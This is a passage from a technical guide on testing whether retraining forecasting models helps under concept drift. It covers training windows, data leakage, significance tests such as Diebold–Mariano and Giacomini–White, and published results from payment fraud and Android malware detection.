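Step 5 uses the stored prediction because the insurer will have retrained on other claims before the cost of a month-40 claim arrives. A later model's prediction for that claim would come too late to be useful. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) handles this by keeping each case in a queue with its original prediction until its label arrives. The case counts toward the score and enters the training set only after that.

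*Forecasting* (2020) notes that the origin can move with or without refitting the model. The frozen model is not refitted. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* points out that the tester also has to choose the length of the test, how far ahead to predict and how far to move the origin each time. The insurer's test covers 24 months, with predictions one month ahead and the origin moving one month at a time.

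### What each comparison isolates

A model retrained on an expanding window has newer data than a frozen model, but it also has more data and comes from a different random fit. More data or a lucky fit could improve its performance even if nothing in the world had changed. Training additional models can separate these effects.

Suppose the insurer receives ten claims a month and uses the average cost of past claims as its prediction. Individual costs vary around the true average with a standard deviation of €1,000. In one scenario the true average never changes, and in the other it rises by €200 at the start of month 49. The table gives the excess error for month 60, with costs measured in thousands of euros.

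| Model | Training months, to predict month 40 | Training months, to predict month 60 | Error if nothing changes | Error after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1–34 | 1–34 | 0.0029 | 0.0429 |
| Expanding | 1–37 | 1–57 | 0.0018 | 0.0301 |
| Expanding, thinned to 340 claims | 1–37 | 1–57 | 0.0029 | 0.0313 |
| Rolling, 12 months | 26–37 | 46–57 | 0.0083 | 0.0108 |
| Frozen, 12 months | 23–34 | 23–34 | 0.0083 | 0.0483 |

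The thinned model trains on 340 claims, as many as the frozen model, drawn evenly from all available months. If nothing changes, the expanding model's error is 40% lower than the frozen model's, but the thinned model's error is no lower than the frozen model's, so the whole gain comes from sample size. After the rise, the expanding model's error is 0.0128 lower than the frozen model's. Of that difference, 0.0116 comes from newer claims and 0.0012 from having more claims.

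The last row is the control for the rolling model. It has the same number of claims, but older ones, so the gap between 0.0483 and 0.0108 is due to freshness alone. As in the bank's timeline, comparing the rolling and expanding models shows the effect of dropping old data.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compares models that write news headlines, trained on the older half, the newer half or a random half of articles from 1994 to 2003. The three training sets were similar in size, and all the models took the same test. Models trained on the older half lost about half of their lead over a baseline that copies its input. Models trained on the random half did about as well as those trained on the newer half, so the old articles did little harm when mixed with recent ones.

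For *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), researchers trained a model for every combination of period and training-set size, from 1.25 to 40 million words, and tested each on all other periods. *Mitigating Temporal-Drift* (2021) reports a simpler test that used the same number of training examples at every step. In that test, accuracy at finding names in text still rose as the training data came closer in time to the test data.

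Without a control for the amount of training data, a gain from retraining could come from newer data or simply from more data. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) tested models trained up to successive dates on the same later data, and took the generally worse results of older models as confirmation of concept drift. But each later model had also trained on more data.

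The last control is a refit of the frozen model on the same data with a new random seed. Many models depend on random numbers, such as those that set their starting weights or the order of their training data. The refit has no new information, so any gain over the original is noise.

The noise from randomness in training varies a lot between models. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026), which studies recognizing people by their typing rhythm, three training runs on identical data showed that this randomness accounted for 58% of one model's variation between test groups and 19% of another's. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), retraining an image generator with a new seed moved its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*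 (2026) reports that variation between seeds was negligible next to the differences between models.

The random seed matters more for the frozen model than for the others, because the frozen model is fitted once and used for all 24 months, while the expanding model is refitted with a new seed every month. One unlucky frozen fit can therefore make retraining look better than it is throughout the test. The insurer can avoid this by fitting the frozen model with several seeds and averaging the scores.

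### Leaks that flatter retraining

The simplest leak is training on labels that had not yet arrived. If the insurer predicts month 40 with a model trained on months 1 to 39, it ignores the two-month delay. This gives the frozen model two extra months of data once, but it gives the retrained models two extra months at every origin. The retrained models would then start to adapt to the month 49 rise when predicting month 50, although the first costs from after the rise would not actually be available until the forecast for month 52.

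Putting the data in date order doesn't stop a model from training on outcomes that weren't yet known. In Rahman and Tabassum's yearly timeline, for example, the rolling model for 2015 trains on loans from 2014, but a lender wouldn't have known most of their outcomes when 2015 began.

The opposite mistake is to treat a missing label as a negative one. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that a fraudulent card payment may take weeks to confirm. If 2% of payments are fraudulent and customers have reported half of those, a bank that counts every unreported payment as genuine trains on a fraud rate of 1%. This makes retraining look worse than it would with a proper delay before payments are labeled.

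A less obvious leak comes from using data before they were available. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, examined 128,656 batches of forecasts for British wind power, solar power and electricity demand. The archive labels each batch with the time its weather model started, but traders get it hours later. If a researcher picks the latest batch labeled before the day-ahead auction closes, and it is based on the American weather model GFS, traders would not yet have had it on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The auction follows British clock time, so in summer it closes an hour earlier relative to the weather models, before the batch comes out.

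The batches chosen this way were between 9% less accurate and 24% more accurate than those traders could safely have used, depending on the variable, weather model, auction and season. They were sometimes less accurate because the quality of the demand forecasts depended on the time of day the weather model started.

The recorded outcomes also changed. Alfalah compared copies of the records from June and October 2026 and found that wind generation had changed for each of the 32 days before the June copy, typically by 0.9%. Such revisions affect the newest data, which only the retrained models use, since the frozen model's data became final long ago. Alfalah recommends leaving out outcomes that may still change, or storing each value as first published. For forecasts, the insurer could similarly save every input with its arrival time, so that it can replay any past date exactly.

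A third leak comes from preparing the data before dividing them by date. *bioLeak* (2026) describes it as preprocessing that uses information estimated from future observations. In *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), a study of lakes on glaciers, three common steps have this flaw: filling gaps from the values on both sides, smoothing with an average centered on each day, and attaching whole-season statistics to every day. If the insurer replaces month 39's average cost with the average of months 38, 39 and 40, the input includes the month 40 cost that the model is supposed to predict. The average cost over all 60 months is €40 higher because of the later rise, so subtracting it from every claim makes the data for month 40 depend on what happens in month 49.

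Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured this leak with a neural network that predicts daily temperatures from those of previous days. They cut the series into short overlapping sequences either before or after dividing it into training and test data. Cutting first lets training and test sequences share days. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, cutting first lowered the measured error by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 degrees to 2.30. With a single split by date, the difference was usually below 5%. Even when the series was divided first, the ten-fold test trained on days after the test block, so it didn't reproduce real forecasting conditions.

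Finally, the insurer can leak information from the test period by using it to choose settings. Suppose it tries five window lengths on months 37 to 60 and reports the best score. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, the best score would overstate performance by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. The frozen model has no window to tune, so it gets no such advantage. In practice, the five scores share the same test months, which makes the advantage smaller but rarely removes it.

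*Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought*, a blog post on dividing dated data, describes a "walk-forward" method that has this weakness. It retrains many models on successive windows and picks the one with the best combined predictions for the following periods, so the winner's score comes from the same data that selected it. The post suggests holding out some of the test data. The insurer could choose its window by running the same replay on months 1 to 36, or choose again at each origin using only the outcomes it had by then. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) applies the second approach to Covid-19 in Ontario. It uses 12 expanding training sets, each followed by a 12-week test block, and every preprocessing step and setting depends only on data from before the block.

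### One split, many origins or a running test

A single split by date has one forecast origin. The insurer would train on months 1 to 34 and predict months 37 to 60, which tests only the frozen model. Rolling-origin evaluation has 24 origins here, so it can test a retraining schedule, but it needs up to 24 fits of every model. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) adds that rolling-origin evaluation covers more conditions, such as different seasons.

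The third option is interleaved test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. Each case first tests the model and then trains it, which suits models that update with every case. The method normally assumes that labels arrive promptly, but *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes a variant for fraud detection that collects cases in chunks until their labels arrive.

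The running average of all test-then-train errors reacts slowly to changes in the error rate. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes that every past prediction influences the latest figure, and that sliding windows or fading factors can reduce the influence of old ones. If the error rate is 10% for 36 months and 20% for the next six, the running average is 11.4%, while the average over the last six months is 20%. With a fading factor that counts each month 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the average is 14.7%. The sliding window or fading factor affects only the score, so the model can train on a different window.

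Random cross-validation ignores dates, but it uses the data efficiently, which can matter more when the process is stable. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019), it gave the best estimates of later error on 31 stable real series but some of the worst on 31 unstable ones, where tests on later data gave the best estimates.

### Simulations of validation under drift

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, tested eight schemes on simulated series whose behavior changed over time. For each of 11 kinds of process, he generated 1,000 series of 10,000 observations, with each value depending on up to five earlier ones. He trained a model on the first 8,000 observations and measured its true loss on the last 2,000. He then applied each scheme to only the first 8,000 observations and compared its estimate with the true loss.

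The loss is the share of the outcome's variance that the model does not explain. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for linear regression. Cross-validation and the three expanding and rolling schemes used ten splits.

| Scheme | No change | Coefficients shrink by 10% | Coefficients jump | Coefficients cycle | Average wanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 1.8 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 15.2 |
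| Cross-validation in time blocks | 1.8 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Expanding window, tested on next block | 1.9 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Expanding window, tested on all later data | 2.0 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Rolling window, tested on next block | 1.9 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| Last 10% of the data | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.9 |

Cross-validation was slightly better than date-ordered schemes when nothing changed and when the coefficients moved in cycles, since the old conditions returned. Date-ordered schemes did better when the coefficients changed and did not return to their old values. When the average of the series wandered, random cross-validation was by far the worst, while cross-validation in blocks did about as well as the best method.

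Schnaubelt attributes this to two effects. Date-ordered schemes train on fewer observations, which raises the estimation error, but they test each model on data closer in time to its training data, which can reduce the error from drift. He then varied how much the coefficients shrank over the series. When they shrank by less than about 6%, all schemes except the last block did about equally well. Between 6% and 18%, the expanding-window schemes did best, and beyond 18%, testing on the last block alone did best. With a 10% decline but fewer than 2,000 observations, cross-validation did best because every scheme was short of training data.

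The same pattern appeared in daily data for S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, where the models predicted whether a stock would beat the median. For random forests, random cross-validation's estimate of the error rate was off by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for the expanding window tested on all later data. That half-point difference is large in a field where 54% accuracy is typical and guessing gives 50%.

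Schnaubelt's target was the loss of a frozen model, trained once and then left unchanged for 2,000 steps. His results are good evidence on how to estimate that loss, but they don't directly show which scheme would best rank retraining schedules. None of the schemes can account for a break that comes after the data end. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that even a date-ordered test will then grossly underestimate the future error.

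### When a rising error is misleading

Many systems monitor the test-then-train error and retrain when it rises. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) analyzes when this is justified, assuming a training method that gets as close as desired to the best model in its family, given enough data. If the best possible loss stays constant over time, the old model's error rises exactly when training on new data would produce a better model. If the best possible loss changes, the error can rise when retraining wouldn't help, or fail to rise when it would.

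One example of a false alarm starts with two equally common kinds of case, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. A model that predicts 1 above x = ½ makes no errors. Then a third of all labels flip at random. The model's error rises to ⅓, but no other cutoff does better, so retraining can't help.

An alarm that monitors a model's error can miss a change that makes a better model possible. Suppose there are four equally common cases: x = −1 with label 0, x = 0 with label 0, x = 0 with label 1, and x = 1 with label 1. A model that predicts 1 when x is above −½ gets one case in four wrong, and no cutoff can avoid an error because the two cases at x = 0 have different labels. Now the case at x = 0 with label 1 moves to x = ½. The old model still gets one case in four wrong, so monitoring its error would not detect the change, but a new cutoff at ¼ would make no errors.

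Running a retrained model next to the frozen one on the same claims avoids both problems. When the labels become noisier, the errors of both models rise together and the gap between them stays at zero. In the second example, the gap opens even though the frozen model's error is flat. The insurer should therefore base its decision on the gap, and use a significance test to check whether chance could explain it.

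Hinder and colleagues tested eight kinds of model on 11 datasets. Accuracy fell in nearly every case when only the inputs changed, and also when the relation between inputs and labels changed. You therefore can't tell from a rising error which kind of drift has occurred, and old data can remain useful when only the inputs have changed.

### Scores for each period

A single average over the test can hide the most important result. In the insurer's second scenario, the average cost rises by €200 at the start of month 49. The average excess errors are as follows:

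| Test months | Frozen | Expanding | Rolling, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37–48, before the rise | 0.0029 | 0.0026 | 0.0083 |
| 49–51, no new costs known yet | 0.0429 | 0.0421 | 0.0483 |
| 52–60 | 0.0429 | 0.0349 | 0.0238 |
| All 24 months | 0.0229 | 0.0196 | 0.0191 |

Over all 24 months, the expanding and rolling models had almost the same error. But the rolling model's error was three times the expanding model's before the rise and about a third lower from month 52 on. The test would have clearly favored the expanding model if it had ended at month 51, and the rolling model if it had run for another year. Retraining could not help in months 49 to 51 because the label delay kept every model from learning about the rise.

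In Alfalah's data, a batch from one European weather model was still unpublished at an intraday auction on 57% of winter days. The batch regularly came too late until the vendor shortened its publication delay in late 2024, and usually came in time afterwards. Alfalah notes that the 57% describes neither period. The temporal drift matrix of Holzinger and Colletti is a finer version of this before-and-after breakdown.

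The choice of measure also affects comparisons between periods. Prati and de Faria recommend recall, the share of frauds a model catches, and specificity, the share of genuine payments it doesn't flag, because pure label shift doesn't change them. It does change precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. A model with 80% recall and 90% specificity has a precision of 7.5% when 1% of payments are fraudulent and 14% when 2% are. A monthly chart of precision would make the model look almost twice as good even though only the share of fraudulent payments had changed.

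Recall can also be undefined over short periods. In a month without fraud, it is zero divided by zero, and some software reports this as 0 or 1, which puts a false drop or peak in the chart. Prati and de Faria report no value for such months.

When outcomes for the latest months are still incomplete, one method is to count each pending case according to the model's own probabilities, so a payment with a 30% fraud score counts as 0.3 of a fraud and 0.7 of a genuine payment. The estimate is biased if the probabilities are wrong. In experiments, it recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity.

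## How to tell a real gain from noise

Running a frozen and a retrained model on the same claims gives the insurer one loss per model per month. Subtracting the retrained model's loss from the frozen model's gives the monthly differences $d_1, \dots, d_P$, where $P$ is the number of test months. A positive difference means that retraining helped that month. The differences will scatter around zero even if nothing has changed, so the insurer needs to know how large their average must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

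### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard tool is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/P}}, \qquad \omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j\ge 1}\gamma_j$$

$\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences j months apart. Their sum, ω², is the *long-run variance*, and $\hat\omega^2$ is its estimate. If the true average is zero and the test is long, DM is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

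Suppose the 24 differences have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.040. If the months are independent, the standard error is 0.040/√24, or 0.0082, and DM is about 1.2. Chance alone produces a value at least that far from zero 22% of the time. But neighboring months often resemble each other, partly because the models that predict them share most of their training data. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.3 and fades geometrically after that, the long-run variance is 1.3/0.7 = 1.86 times the ordinary variance, and DM drops to about 0.9.

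The table shows how many months the insurer would need if the true mean and standard deviation were the ones it measured.

| Correlation between neighboring months | DM after 24 months | Months until the expected DM is 2 | Months for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 64 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 119 | 233 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 256 | 502 |

Even with 119 months, the test would miss the gain about half the time, because the measured value would fall below 2 as often as above it. An insurer with a two-year test could therefore easily get no significant result from a useful retraining scheme. A ten-year test would have more power, but its early months may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

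Having more claims per month doesn't make up for having few months, just as a million loans from one crisis are only one example of a crisis. Treating the claims as independent would make the standard error far too small.

With only 24 months, the long-run variance is also hard to estimate. *ForeComp* (2026) describes a software package that includes several versions of these tests designed for short samples. One splits the series into blocks and uses a t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of blocks. With six blocks of four months, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.57.

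### Two windows, one model

The normal approximation needs the differences to keep a positive long-run variance as the data grow, and two training windows can violate this. Suppose the cost of a claim never changes on average, and two models predict the next cost y with the averages a and b of different stretches of the past. The difference in squared error is

$$(y-a)^2 - (y-b)^2 = (b-a)(2y-a-b)$$

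As the windows lengthen, a and b approach the same true average, so b − a and every monthly difference shrink to zero. If the test period grows in proportion to the windows, the average difference and its standard error shrink at the same rate. The distribution of their ratio then need not approach a normal curve centered on zero, however much data the insurer collects.

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, credit Clark and McCracken with the point that the approximation fails whenever the two models' errors are identical at the true parameter values. Econometricians first met this problem with *nested* models, where the larger model is the smaller one plus extra inputs, but it also arises when one model is trained on two different windows and nothing drifts.

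Kenneth West's 1996 theory tests whether two models have equal loss at their true parameter values. It covers expanding windows and corrects the standard error for noise in the estimated parameters. When comparing two training windows for the same model, though, the hypothesis of equal loss is automatically true if conditions are stable, and the theory's assumption of stationary data fails if they change.

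Clark and McCracken's test from 2001 handles nested models. It checks whether the smaller model's errors are related to the gap between the two forecasts, which would mean that the extra inputs carry information. The statistic isn't normal, so they computed special critical values that depend on the number of extra inputs and on whether the window is frozen, rolling or expanding. Clark and West found a simpler route in 2006 and 2007. The larger model pays a penalty for estimating extra parameters, so they remove that penalty from its loss:

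$$\text{adjusted difference} = e_1^2 - \left[e_2^2 - (\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\right]$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the smaller and larger models. The adjusted statistic is approximately normal, so forecasters can use standard normal tables.

These tests can detect a real effect even when estimating it doesn't improve forecasts. Suppose a small model always predicts 0 and a larger one predicts the average of the last 25 observations, when the true level is 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. On average they predict equally well, because the small model's excess error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the larger one's is 1/25 = 0.04. But the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.08, so Clark and West's adjusted difference favors the larger model by 0.08. Over a long enough test period, the test would correctly show that the level isn't zero, although estimating it from 25 observations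 wouldn't improve the forecasts. Similarly, the insurer could add a term for claims after month 49 and use the same test to show that costs had changed, but it still wouldn't know whether retraining would improve its forecasts.

### Testing the method instead of the model

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) ask which forecasting method will do better, counting the estimation procedure and window length as part of the method. Their null hypothesis of equal loss is true in the example with 25 observations. In the published version, Giacomini and White (2006) stress that the models may be misspecified, as any model with fixed coefficients is under concept drift.

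Their theory keeps the training window below some fixed length while the test period grows. The estimated parameters therefore never converge, and the variance of the difference between two windows does not shrink to zero. The theory also allows the data to change over time, which makes it attractive for studying drift. However, a bounded window "rules out the use of a recursive forecasting scheme", which is the expanding window. An insurer could cap its window at 20 years to satisfy the condition on paper, but the theory describes tests much longer than the window, and a 24-month test is far shorter.

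The test can also check whether the better method is predictable. The forecaster picks variables $h_t$ known at the forecast origin, such as a constant and last month's difference, and computes

$$T = P\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z, \qquad \bar Z = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t h_t\, d_{t+1}$$

where $\hat\Omega$ estimates the variance of the products $h_t d_{t+1}$. Under the null hypothesis, T follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables in $h_t$. If the test rejects, Giacomini and White suggest regressing the past differences on $h_t$ and using whichever method the regression favors for the next period. The insurer might learn in this way that retraining helps mainly after repair prices have moved. If it leaves that variable out of $h_t$, the test may have no power to find the pattern.

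McCracken (2019) found in a simulation study, also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, that the test of equal average loss also fails for frozen models. Suppose the larger model in the example above is fitted only once, on 25 observations that happen to average 0.5 instead of the true 0.2. Its excess error stays at 0.3² = 0.09, against 0.04 for the model that predicts 0. A longer test period makes the estimate of this difference more precise, so the test eventually always rejects, even though models fitted this way are on average just as good as the one that predicts 0. The theorem therefore covers neither model in the simplest comparison, frozen against expanding.

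The objection matters less if the insurer only wants to evaluate the frozen model it is using. It can then treat that model as a fixed rule, regardless of the luck involved in fitting it. But it can't infer from the result how the next frozen model would perform.

With rolling windows the theorem does hold, but it needs a lot of data. An unusual month stays in a 12-month training window for 12 refits and affects all 12 predictions, so differences up to 11 months apart are correlated. For forecasts one period ahead, McCracken's 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 9% of the time with 25 test periods and 3% to 7% of the time with more periods. When the two methods did differ, it usually detected the difference less than 20% of the time unless there were 1,000 test periods. McCracken also points to later tests that allow expanding windows, by Clark and McCracken (2015) and Timmermann and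 Zhu (2017).

### Models with many parameters

Estimation error shrinks slowly in machine learning models because they have so many parameters. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (Escanciano and Parra, 2024) gives conditions under which the ordinary test is still valid for the loss a model would have with its ideal parameters. The estimation error must shrink fast enough, and the parameters that training aims for must also minimize the loss used for scoring. The proof covers a model fitted once, though Escanciano and Parra expect that it could extend to rolling and expanding windows. They recommend a test period shorter than the training period, which is in tension with the need for long tests in the table above.

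The condition on the loss is easy to break. Suppose the insurer trains a fraud model on squared error but scores it with $(1+4y)(y-p)^2$, which counts each fraud five times as heavily. For claims with a true fraud probability of 20%, a model that predicts 21% has an average loss 0.0126 *lower* than one that predicts 20%, while a model that predicts 19% has an average loss 0.0130 higher. Under plain squared error, either mistake raises the average loss by 0.0001. With the weighted loss, a model that happens to predict slightly too high can therefore look better than an accurate one.

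*Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (Quaini, 2026) adds a correction to each loss that cancels this effect. For the weighted fraud loss, the correction is $-8p(1-p)(y-p)$. Other models need a second regression to estimate it. The method allows refitting at every date on overlapping windows, as long as there is a gap between each training window and the data being predicted.

Quaini simulated pairs of lasso models (linear regressions that set many coefficients to zero) whose ideal versions had equal loss, with 1,000 test dates, equally long training windows and five refits. The ordinary 5% test found a significant difference 34% to 54% of the time, depending on the number of inputs. With the correction, the rate was 7% to 9%. Resampling the uncorrected losses, a common way to get more reliable critical values, hardly helped. With refitting at each of 500 dates, the rate was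 36% without the correction and 5% with it. The benefit was smaller for neural networks, where false alarms fell from 15% to 8% in one setting. The correction also made some real differences harder to detect.

None of this solves the problem of comparing two windows. Quaini's proof assumes stationary data and differences whose variance stays positive. If the same model is trained in the same way on two windows, the corrections are identical at the true parameters and cancel, so the variance of the differences is zero again.

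Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, apply a similar correction to the Sharpe ratio of portfolios built on return forecasts, and their method covers fixed, moving and expanding windows. On US stock data, the strongest gains from buying stocks with high forecasts and selling those with low ones stayed significant after the correction. No strategy that timed the whole market significantly beat its benchmarks, with or without the correction. The method can show that a set of inputs has value, but it can't rank the windows, because it estimates the Sharpe ratio that a portfolio rule would earn with the true expected returns, and that ratio is the same for every training window.

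### Trying several windows and reporting the best

Researchers who forecast exchange rates have used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, among others, and usually report results for only one. Picking the best of five windows inflates both the score and the false-positive rate. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Tests on overlapping windows are correlated, so the true rate is lower, but Rossi and Inoue still found false positives more than 13% of the time in simulations with 200 observations. When they searched every window from 30 to 170 observations, the rate was 17.5% to 25.3%, depending on the test. The excess persisted in their large-sample calculations, so collecting more data doesn't remove it.

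One remedy is to compute the statistic for every window size from 15% to 85% of the sample and judge the results together. For two models that are not nested, the researcher can compare the largest absolute value with 2.75 instead of 1.96, or compare the average absolute value with 1.74. A best window with a statistic of 2.4 would look significant on its own but fail the first test.

Searching over windows can also strengthen a finding. Rossi and Inoue tested economic models of exchange rates against a forecast of no change, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008. With the conventional 120-month window, a model based on interest rate differences significantly beat the no-change forecast for two countries, Canada and Italy. Their test, which searches over windows, found much more evidence of predictability, mostly at shorter windows, and they interpret this as a sign that the relations were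 unstable. Fixing one window in advance avoids false positives from searching but may hide a real effect.

Rossi and Inoue compare two different models trained on the same window, and their main test assumes stationary data under the null hypothesis, so it doesn't directly show the insurer which window to choose for one model. An insurer that compares five windows with a frozen benchmark can test each at the 1% significance level, which raises the cutoff to 2.58. Halbert White's "reality check" from 2000 loses less power when the windows give similar results. It resamples the loss differences to estimate how good the best of several methods would look if none of them beat the benchmark.

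### Where in the test the gain arose

A significant average can still come from a single episode. In the first example, the differences have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.040. They could be 24 months of modest gains and losses, or one month with a gain of 0.19 and 23 months that average 0.002. Without the correction for autocorrelation, DM is 1.2 in both cases.

A plot of the running total of monthly gains from retraining, $d_1 + \dots + d_t$, helps distinguish a real gain from noise. The line rises while retraining helps, falls while it hurts, and jumps when one month accounts for most of the total. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch made such plots familiar in research on stock returns, where they showed that much of the apparent success of popular forecasting models came from the oil shock of 1973–1975.

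For the insurer's frozen model and its 12-month rolling model, the expected running total falls to −0.081 by month 51 and then climbs to 0.091 by month 60, so the rolling model's whole advantage comes from the last nine months. But noise alone also produces slopes that look meaningful. With a monthly standard deviation of 0.040, a running total with no true gain is typically about 0.20 from zero after 24 months, more than twice the insurer's final gain. A slope is more convincing if it begins when an event the insurer can identify reached the training data.

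If retraining helps mainly after breaks, the number of breaks in the test matters more than the number of months. Suppose breaks come at random, once every three years on average. A two-year test then contains no breaks 51% of the time, one 34% of the time and more than one 14% of the time. If there is no break, the test will usually make retraining look useless. A single break shows how the schemes handled that break, but not how much the gain varies between breaks.

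Suppose the insurer has two breaks to compare, and retraining gained 0.07 after one and 0.10 after the other. If each break counts as one observation, the average gain is 0.085, with a standard error of 0.015 and a t value of 5.7. The 5% cutoff for two observations is 12.7, so these gains are not significant even though they are large and similar. The insurer can find more breaks by replaying older records or by running the same test in several countries whose costs change at different times.

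## Results from fraud, malware, lending and hospitals

Few published field tests cover more than one or two breaks, and fewer still compare a frozen model, an expanding window and a rolling window on the same data. The tests do show that models degrade at very different rates. A malware detector for phones can miss half of malicious apps two or three years after its training data end, while a model trained on ten-year-old records to predict deaths in intensive care ranks patients by risk almost as well as a new one.

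In fraud and malware, part of the drift is deliberate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) lists several sources of change in malware. Malware writers fix bugs, add functions, and pack or encrypt their code to evade detectors. The compilers and libraries they use also change, and new families appear. Tests on archived data capture these changes only partly, because the writers of the archived malware were reacting to the antivirus products of their day, not to the model under test. A replay therefore can't show how quickly they would have adapted to that model or to its retrained versions.

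### Payment fraud

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used 590,540 payment transactions from a dataset that the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society released in 2019. Ozechi trained a model on the earliest 60% and kept it frozen, then divided the rest into four consecutive test periods of 59,054 transactions each. The model was an Isolation Forest, which is trained without fraud labels. It splits the data at random and flags transactions that can be separated from the others in a few splits. Ozechi also trained a new model on each test period alone, and scored all five models on all four periods.

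The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It fell by 24% to 30% between the first and fourth periods, depending on the model. The frozen model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The retrained models' F1 stayed 6.4% to 9.5% above the frozen model's, a difference of about 0.02.

Most of the decline in these figures must have a cause other than model aging. Every model declined, including the one fitted to the fourth period, which did worse on that period than on the first even though it can't have been out of date. The later frauds were evidently harder to find with this method, whatever data the model had learned from.

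The gain from retraining is doubtful for a similar reason. The model fitted to the third period had the best F1 in the first, so its training data came from after the test period. The model fitted to the fourth period had the largest area under the precision-recall curve in all four periods, including those long before its training data, so the recency of that data doesn't explain its advantage. A clean test would use only the six pairings in which the training period comes before the test period.

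Ozechi found no sign that fraudsters had changed the relation between inputs and fraud. A random forest trained on the labelled first 60% of the data showed no significant loss of AUC in any later period, and adding the fraud label to the inputs didn't help a classifier tell the periods apart. The inputs did shift, with 54% to 70% of the 376 features changing significantly. The fraud rate fell from 4.3% to 3.1% over the first three periods, which lowers precision and therefore F1. But F1 fell again in the fourth period, even though the rate recovered to 3.8%. With so few frauds, the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out that fraudsters adapted.

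There is no accuracy result for an expanding window either. Ozechi fit models to all the data up to each period, but used them to compare explanations of their decisions.

### Malware

Android malware detection has the longest record of tests that keep training data older than test data. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two mistakes had inflated F1 scores to as high as 0.99 and made the problem look solved. Many researchers split their data in ways that let a detector learn from apps newer than the ones it was tested on. Many also tested on a far higher share of malware than a phone user would meet. A detector that catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.96 if half the test apps are malicious, but 0.89 if only a tenth are. Pendlebury and colleagues tested three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more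 than three years, under rules that exclude both mistakes. In the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), they add that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the timeline with about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They count an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flag it and harmless if none does. They trained four types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test current performance, and did not update the models afterward. The results for LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees, are typical.

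| Test apps from | F1 (%) | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector missed most new malware but rarely flagged harmless apps. One would expect this if malware writers changed their code to avoid detection and developers of ordinary apps had no reason to. Kalný and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chow and others that also found that harmless apps contributed very little to drift.

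The F1 column exaggerates the decline. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless apps a year, but found only 794 malicious ones for 2024 and 23 for 2025. If the detector wrongly flags 1.3% of 50,000 harmless apps, it raises 650 false alarms, so its precision would be only 55% even if it caught all 794 malicious apps. Each of these two years counts as much in the average as 2020, which had 46,355 malicious apps. The share of missed malware measures the decline better because it doesn't depend on this mix, and it still rose from 2% to 64%.

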